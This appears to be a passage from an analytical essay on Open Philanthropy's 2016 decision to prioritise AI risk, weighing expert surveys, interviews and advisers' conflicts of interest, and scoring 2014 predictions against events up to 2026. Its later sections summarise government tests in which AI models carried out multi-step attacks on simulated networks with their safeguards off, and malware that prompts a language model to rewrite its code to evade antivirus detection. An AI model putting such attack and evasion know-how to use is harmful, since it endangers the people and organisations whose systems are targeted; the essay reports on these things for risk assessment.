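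One source was a 2012–13 survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups of experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky thought the TOP100 group was the most useful. Its members gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2024 at the median and by 2034 at the mean, both within his 20-year period. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives an earlier median for the same group, 2022, and a response rate of only 29 per cent.

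Karnofsky did not rely heavily on the survey. He suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. On the other hand, the respondents might not have allowed for how fast the field was growing. Many of these doubts came from Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for GiveWell and reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for the project.

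He put much more weight on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another machine learning researcher. They and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI could not yet reproduce. They then looked for lines of research that might solve each problem. The list did not seem especially long, some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' estimates pointed to a probability of 10 per cent or more.

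Recent progress made it easier to believe that a few general methods might achieve a great deal. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 per cent. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. By comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5 per cent chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because he expected it to require several slow steps.

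Karnofsky also described what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or less optimistic advisers, so he was doing more than refusing to rule something out. But outsiders could not check the list for gaps because the researchers had not published it, and he acknowledged that it might omit many problems.

The 2014 interviews added little to this estimate but did not contradict it. Mitchell qualified the figure of 20 to 40 years with "probably", and someone who sees a 90 per cent chance that nothing transformative will happen in 20 years could say much the same.

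### Why 20 years mattered

Karnofsky believed that philanthropy often works slowly, by helping researchers, organisations and fields to grow. If that takes decades, a danger that might arrive in 20 years is already urgent. In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 case for prioritising AI risk, he wrote that AI would still have been a focus area if the chance of its arriving that soon had been negligible, but it would not have ranked so high.

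The estimate also weakened an objection that had troubled him for years. He had thought that AI methods would change so much before the danger arrived that any technical work done now would be irrelevant. This is much less of a concern if the danger could arrive within 20 years.

The project judged causes by expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. In an April 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, which is worth as much by this measure as one certain to prevent 500. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI exceeded those of any American policy issue the project had considered by more than enough to offset a 10 per cent probability.

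He committed mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few good grants were ready to make, and staff would have to get to know the field and find people to fund. AI therefore received a bigger "bet" of their time in 2016 than any other focus area, with a review planned after about a year.

### The confidential interviews

Before announcing the decision, staff requested conversations with 35 AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well, and spoke with 25 of them. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff made a particular effort to find sceptics but met fewer than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

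Most of the people staff spoke to had not spent much time on the subject but seemed broadly supportive. Staff wrote that the conversations had moved them "slightly positively", and a small shift seems right. Karnofsky had learned not to read much into the doubts of researchers who hadn't studied the arguments, and such researchers' approval deserves the same caution. The sceptics who declined were also the people most likely to have a good rebuttal. Still, the group was much larger than the three people interviewed in 2014, and it included people outside the circle GiveWell had reached through referrals.

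### What the silence showed

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, because the subject mixed technical and social questions and did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. If he was right, researchers had mostly been silent because they had not engaged with the arguments, as both his friends and the confidential interviews suggested.

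But researchers can have a good reason not to work on a subject without having a detailed rebuttal. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be hundreds or thousands of years away. If Ng was right about the timing, the field's lack of interest was sensible. Karnofsky found no systematic argument for such long timelines, but his case now depended on his own estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, as well as on his interpretation of the field's silence.

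The 2014 interviews were a more direct test than the silence, because an argument someone has made is easier to assess than one that might exist. They also support Karnofsky more than his brief mention of them suggests. GiveWell asked Mitchell and Dietterich, two senior researchers with doubts, for their views, and neither raised a decisive objection in the published notes, though two people are a very small sample.

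The 2015 report makes a more questionable argument about the open letter. Staff did not know whether its signers meant to endorse research on loss of control. If they did, staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, staff thought that signing without a public disclaimer suggested they had not engaged with the question. Staff saw this as a reason for concern too, because the people best placed to examine the risk might be failing to do so.

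Whether the letter counts in favour of concern should depend on what its signers meant. If every possible result of a test would make you more confident, you should have been more confident before you ran it.

Experts could also have produced a strong rebuttal, which would have counted against concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder starts out 50 per cent confident that the risk is worth preparing for. It sees a 25 per cent chance that experts will endorse the concern, raising its confidence to 70 per cent; a 50 per cent chance that they will sign without much thought, raising it to 55; and a 25 per cent chance of a strong rebuttal, lowering it to 20. The average, weighted by these chances, is (0.25 × 70) + (0.5 × 55) + (0.25 × 20) = 50, which matches the funder's starting confidence, so its reasoning is consistent. It would be inconsistent if a rebuttal were impossible, because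 every possible result would then raise the funder's confidence.

Staff had looked for a rebuttal by approaching senior computer scientists, attending the conference and reading the responses to Bostrom. This answers the objection in principle, but how much their failure to find one should count depends on how likely they were to hear of a good rebuttal if it existed. Karnofsky had once suspected that experts were keeping their counterarguments to themselves, and such experts could readily have signed a letter this mild.

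Staff also overlooked signers like Dietterich, whom they had already met. He had thought about runaway improvement, doubted it, and wanted more research anyway. His signature was a reason to fund research, but not evidence that he had failed to engage with the idea.

### Friends, advisers and a grantee

Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", in which its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its views. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were his close friends, and he shared a house with Beckstead. He answered in the essay on hits-based giving that a few exceptional projects would probably account for most of the good Open Philanthropy did, and that he might miss those projects if he refused advice from the people whose judgement he most respected. He proposed to disclose connections, look hard for the best counterarguments and consult staff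 who had no personal ties to the people involved.

This is a reasonable defence of taking the risk, but it doesn't make the 10 per cent estimate any more reliable. The kinds of evidence were also less independent than they look. Steinhardt helped conduct two of the 2014 interviews, attended the conference, reviewed parts of the 2015 report and contributed to the estimate. Russell was an interviewee, and Karnofsky had been impressed that a mainstream researcher like him agreed with Bostrom. Staff also adopted Russell's verdict on the critics.

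Russell also became a grantee in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which he would lead (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Staff had discussed funding his work with him several times before, and began discussing a centre more concretely after making AI a major priority. They wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish AI safety as a field.

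Russell was interested in the long-term effects of AI before GiveWell existed, so the prospect of its money does not explain his concern. The centre was far more ambitious than the short retreat he had suggested in 2014. Staff gave it a 50 per cent chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years and of having a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

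## How the predictions compare with events up to 2026

Several of the predictions from 2014 can now be checked. Russell's have been the most accurate so far. Dietterich was right about malware and seems to have been wrong about the economics of AGI. Mitchell and Karnofsky both looked at least 20 years ahead, so the periods their forecasts cover won't end for years.

| Who | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
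|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Advanced AI probably no significant concern for 20–40 years | Contradicted if it meant experts' concern; open if it meant the danger itself |
| Dietterich | Intelligent malware that alters itself is feasible | Borne out |
| Dietterich | Bots could move share prices with false stories | Open |
| Dietterich | Perhaps no strong economic incentive for AGI | Contradicted |
| Dietterich | Memory limits would prevent runaway improvement | Open, but memory now looks like a weak reason |
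| Russell | Market pressure to improve AI would grow | Borne out |
| Russell | A race to improve and deploy AI would follow | Borne out |
| Russell | Regulation might struggle to keep up | Probably borne out |
| Karnofsky | At least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Open |

### Mitchell's 20 to 40 years

Mitchell's period ends sometime between 2034 and 2054. He was predicting how much people would need to worry, which they can judge only indirectly, from evidence such as what AI systems can do, what harm they cause and what experts think of them.

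Expert opinion has moved a long way from Mitchell's position. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Most of that decade falls within even the shorter version of Mitchell's period.

Not everyone shares the concern. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other, which is closer to Mitchell's worry about unscrupulous people who write viruses. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that the field is "many, many key technical innovations away" from one. But computer scientists hardly discussed the subject in 2014, and people inside the leading companies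 now argue about it in public.

The clearest evidence on capabilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The designers had not planted any route into the harder network, so the two successful models had to find their own.

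Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

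OpenAI built general-purpose models to sell, and the same models are very good at breaking into networks, which counts against Mitchell's argument about incentives. Before it released the first of them, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Mitchell ranked viruses and advanced AI as separate dangers, but the two now overlap.

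Mitchell was wrong if he meant that the field would not be seriously concerned before 2034. If he meant that there would be no serious danger, we do not yet know whether he was right. Reaching 2034 without a disaster would not settle the question, because precautions or luck might have prevented one. We also cannot tell from these events whether Mitchell has changed his mind.

### Dietterich on malware, incentives and memory

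Dietterich told Berger that intelligent malware that mutates over time had not appeared but was feasible. Viruses that scramble their own code by fixed rules are much older than the interview, so malware must do more than mutate to fit his description. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program was experimental and could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

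Google's analysts listed five other malware families with AI features from 2025 and had already seen three of them in live operations. Hackers backed by the Russian government used one against Ukraine, and it queried a language model for commands while it was running. A year later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. Dietterich was right that such malware was feasible, and he had claimed no more than that.

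As for the bots he warned about, language models can certainly write false stories, but evidence about malware does not show whether such stories have moved share prices much.

Dietterich saw much less economic reason to automate work that people already did well, and this doubt about the incentives for AGI has not held up well. In a discussion that Versolexis transcribed, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Customers are paying for help with tasks that include writing and programming, both of which people already did well.

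The companies earning this money say they are close to AGI, and every improvement in the breadth of their models gives them more to sell. That looks like a strong incentive, whether or not the result is called AGI. A defender of Dietterich could reply that customers are buying useful software, not AGI. This is hard to settle because the term has become vague. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has slipped since it was confined to technical papers.

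Memory is a more complicated case because Dietterich was thinking of a single system, like CALO, that fills up its own memory, while developers now improve AI mainly by training new models. If each model helps to build the next, a limit on what one model can store doesn't necessarily limit the whole series.

This removes one obstacle to recursive self-improvement but doesn't show that runaway improvement will happen. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. Newport dismisses the laboratories' talk of models that program better versions of themselves as an old futurist idea. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more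 than a decade away. The institute's cyber tests can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how fast the models improved, not how much of the improvement came from AI. Dietterich may therefore turn out to be right about runaway improvement, though probably not because disks fill up. His public remarks from 2015 don't show what he thinks after the past two years.

### Russell on the race

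Russell expected that as more people used AI, the market pressure to improve it would grow. In 2016, Karnofsky illustrated how much money was entering the field by citing Google's $500 million purchase of the laboratory DeepMind and a $1 billion commitment from OpenAI's funders. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was ten times that commitment. Revenue is different from investment, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more money the companies now compete for.

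The race he predicted also seems to be under way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI, according to Franzen. Amodei would have little need to ask for this if Anthropic could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

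The prediction about regulation is harder to judge, because Russell said only that it "may struggle to keep up", and almost any result short of complete success would fit. Amodei's appeal is some evidence for it, as he wanted more outside observers than existing rules provided. His stake in the matter weakens that evidence, since a large company can benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. Regulators also need tests that can still distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, had to build harder test networks after a model beat its earlier one in April, and within eight months models had beaten the hardest of those too.

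Russell does not seem to have become less worried. An undated summary of a podcast interview, StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, describes him as an advocate of AI safety regulation and control.

### Has transformative AI arrived?

In 2016, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition of transformative AI because people might disagree about whether a change was as large as the industrial revolution. AI meets this definition if it satisfies any one of three criteria.

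One is that AI systems could develop, without human help, a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a change. AI is probably closest to this one, since Croxton reports that it is already speeding up research. But developing a new technology requires choosing the problem, running physical experiments and getting the invention to work outside the laboratory. No AI system has yet done all of this alone for a technology of that importance. If one did so tomorrow, people might take decades to agree on how important the technology was.

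AI would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at a similar cost to people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Karnofsky asked what the systems could do, whether or not employers used them, so low unemployment would not prove that AI falls short. AI still cannot do most jobs, because so many people farm, build, cook, clean or care for others, and no robot can do all that at a similar cost. The wages test is easier to pass because office work tends to be better paid, but a system that does most of an accountant's work while the accountant checks it would not count as working unaided.

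The last criterion covers technologies with AI at their centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they become the main cause of a change on that scale. The cyber results show that AI can already make a large difference in one such area, though one far smaller than a new industrial revolution.

So none of the three criteria has clearly been met. Muehlhauser (2019) later explained how high the bar was in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*. He charted six measures of human well-being and power through recorded history, and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars. But he added that the full effects of AI need not be visible by the deadline, only more or less "locked in", as those of the industrial revolution may have been by 1810.

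This makes the forecast fairer but harder to check, just as someone in 1810 would have struggled to show that the modern world was on its way. Open Philanthropy's wording has also shifted. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence, while Karnofsky had deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2036 should use the 2016 definition.

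### How to score a 10 per cent forecast

Even with a perfect definition of transformative AI, the outcome in 2036 could not prove Karnofsky right or wrong. Suppose he meant exactly 10 per cent, a sceptic said 1 per cent and an enthusiast said 50 per cent. If transformative AI has not arrived, the result favours the sceptic over Karnofsky by only 1.1 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and Karnofsky gave it 90 per cent. If it has arrived, the result favours Karnofsky over the sceptic by 10 to 1, but it favours the enthusiast over Karnofsky by 5 to 1.

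He actually said "at least" 10 per cent, which is even harder to test than an estimate of exactly 10 per cent, because someone who thinks the chance is 12 per cent or 90 per cent could honestly say it.

A large number of forecasts is much more informative. They are commonly assessed with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different events a 10 per cent chance each, and ten of them happen. The ten that happened contribute (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 each and the other 90 contribute (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 each, for an average of 0.09. That is better than the score of about 0.098 for saying 1 per cent every time, or 0.25 for saying 50 per cent.

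Many forecasts of "at least 10 per cent" can also be tested together, but the test can show only that they were too high, not that they were too low. If just two of 100 unrelated events happened, the forecaster was almost certainly too confident, since a result that low would occur about once in 500 times if each event had a 10 per cent chance. If 60 happened, every forecast would still be technically correct, but useless to anyone who needed to know that the real figure was nearer 60 per cent.

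Karnofsky offered a few forecasts for comparison, such as a chance of at most 5 per cent that a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers would reach the market within 20 years. There are too few of these forecasts to show whether his probabilities are reliable.

He also said that a thorough investigation would probably produce an estimate of at least 10 per cent. That claim does not depend on what happens in 2036. Many people would now give a higher estimate, and even Ord's view that AGI could easily take more than a decade is fully consistent with a 10 per cent chance by 2036. But people making estimates now have seen ten more years of progress, so their views do not establish that 10 per cent was the right estimate on the evidence of 2016.

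Mitchell and Dietterich both seem to have expected slower progress in AI than has occurred, and a funder that had waited for a consensus among cautious experts would probably have started late. But their forecasts are not independent tests, because the same burst of progress made both look too low. A slowdown could similarly make later forecasts look too high. A forecaster could also be right about AI's capabilities and how much money it will make, but badly wrong about whether it will be dangerous.
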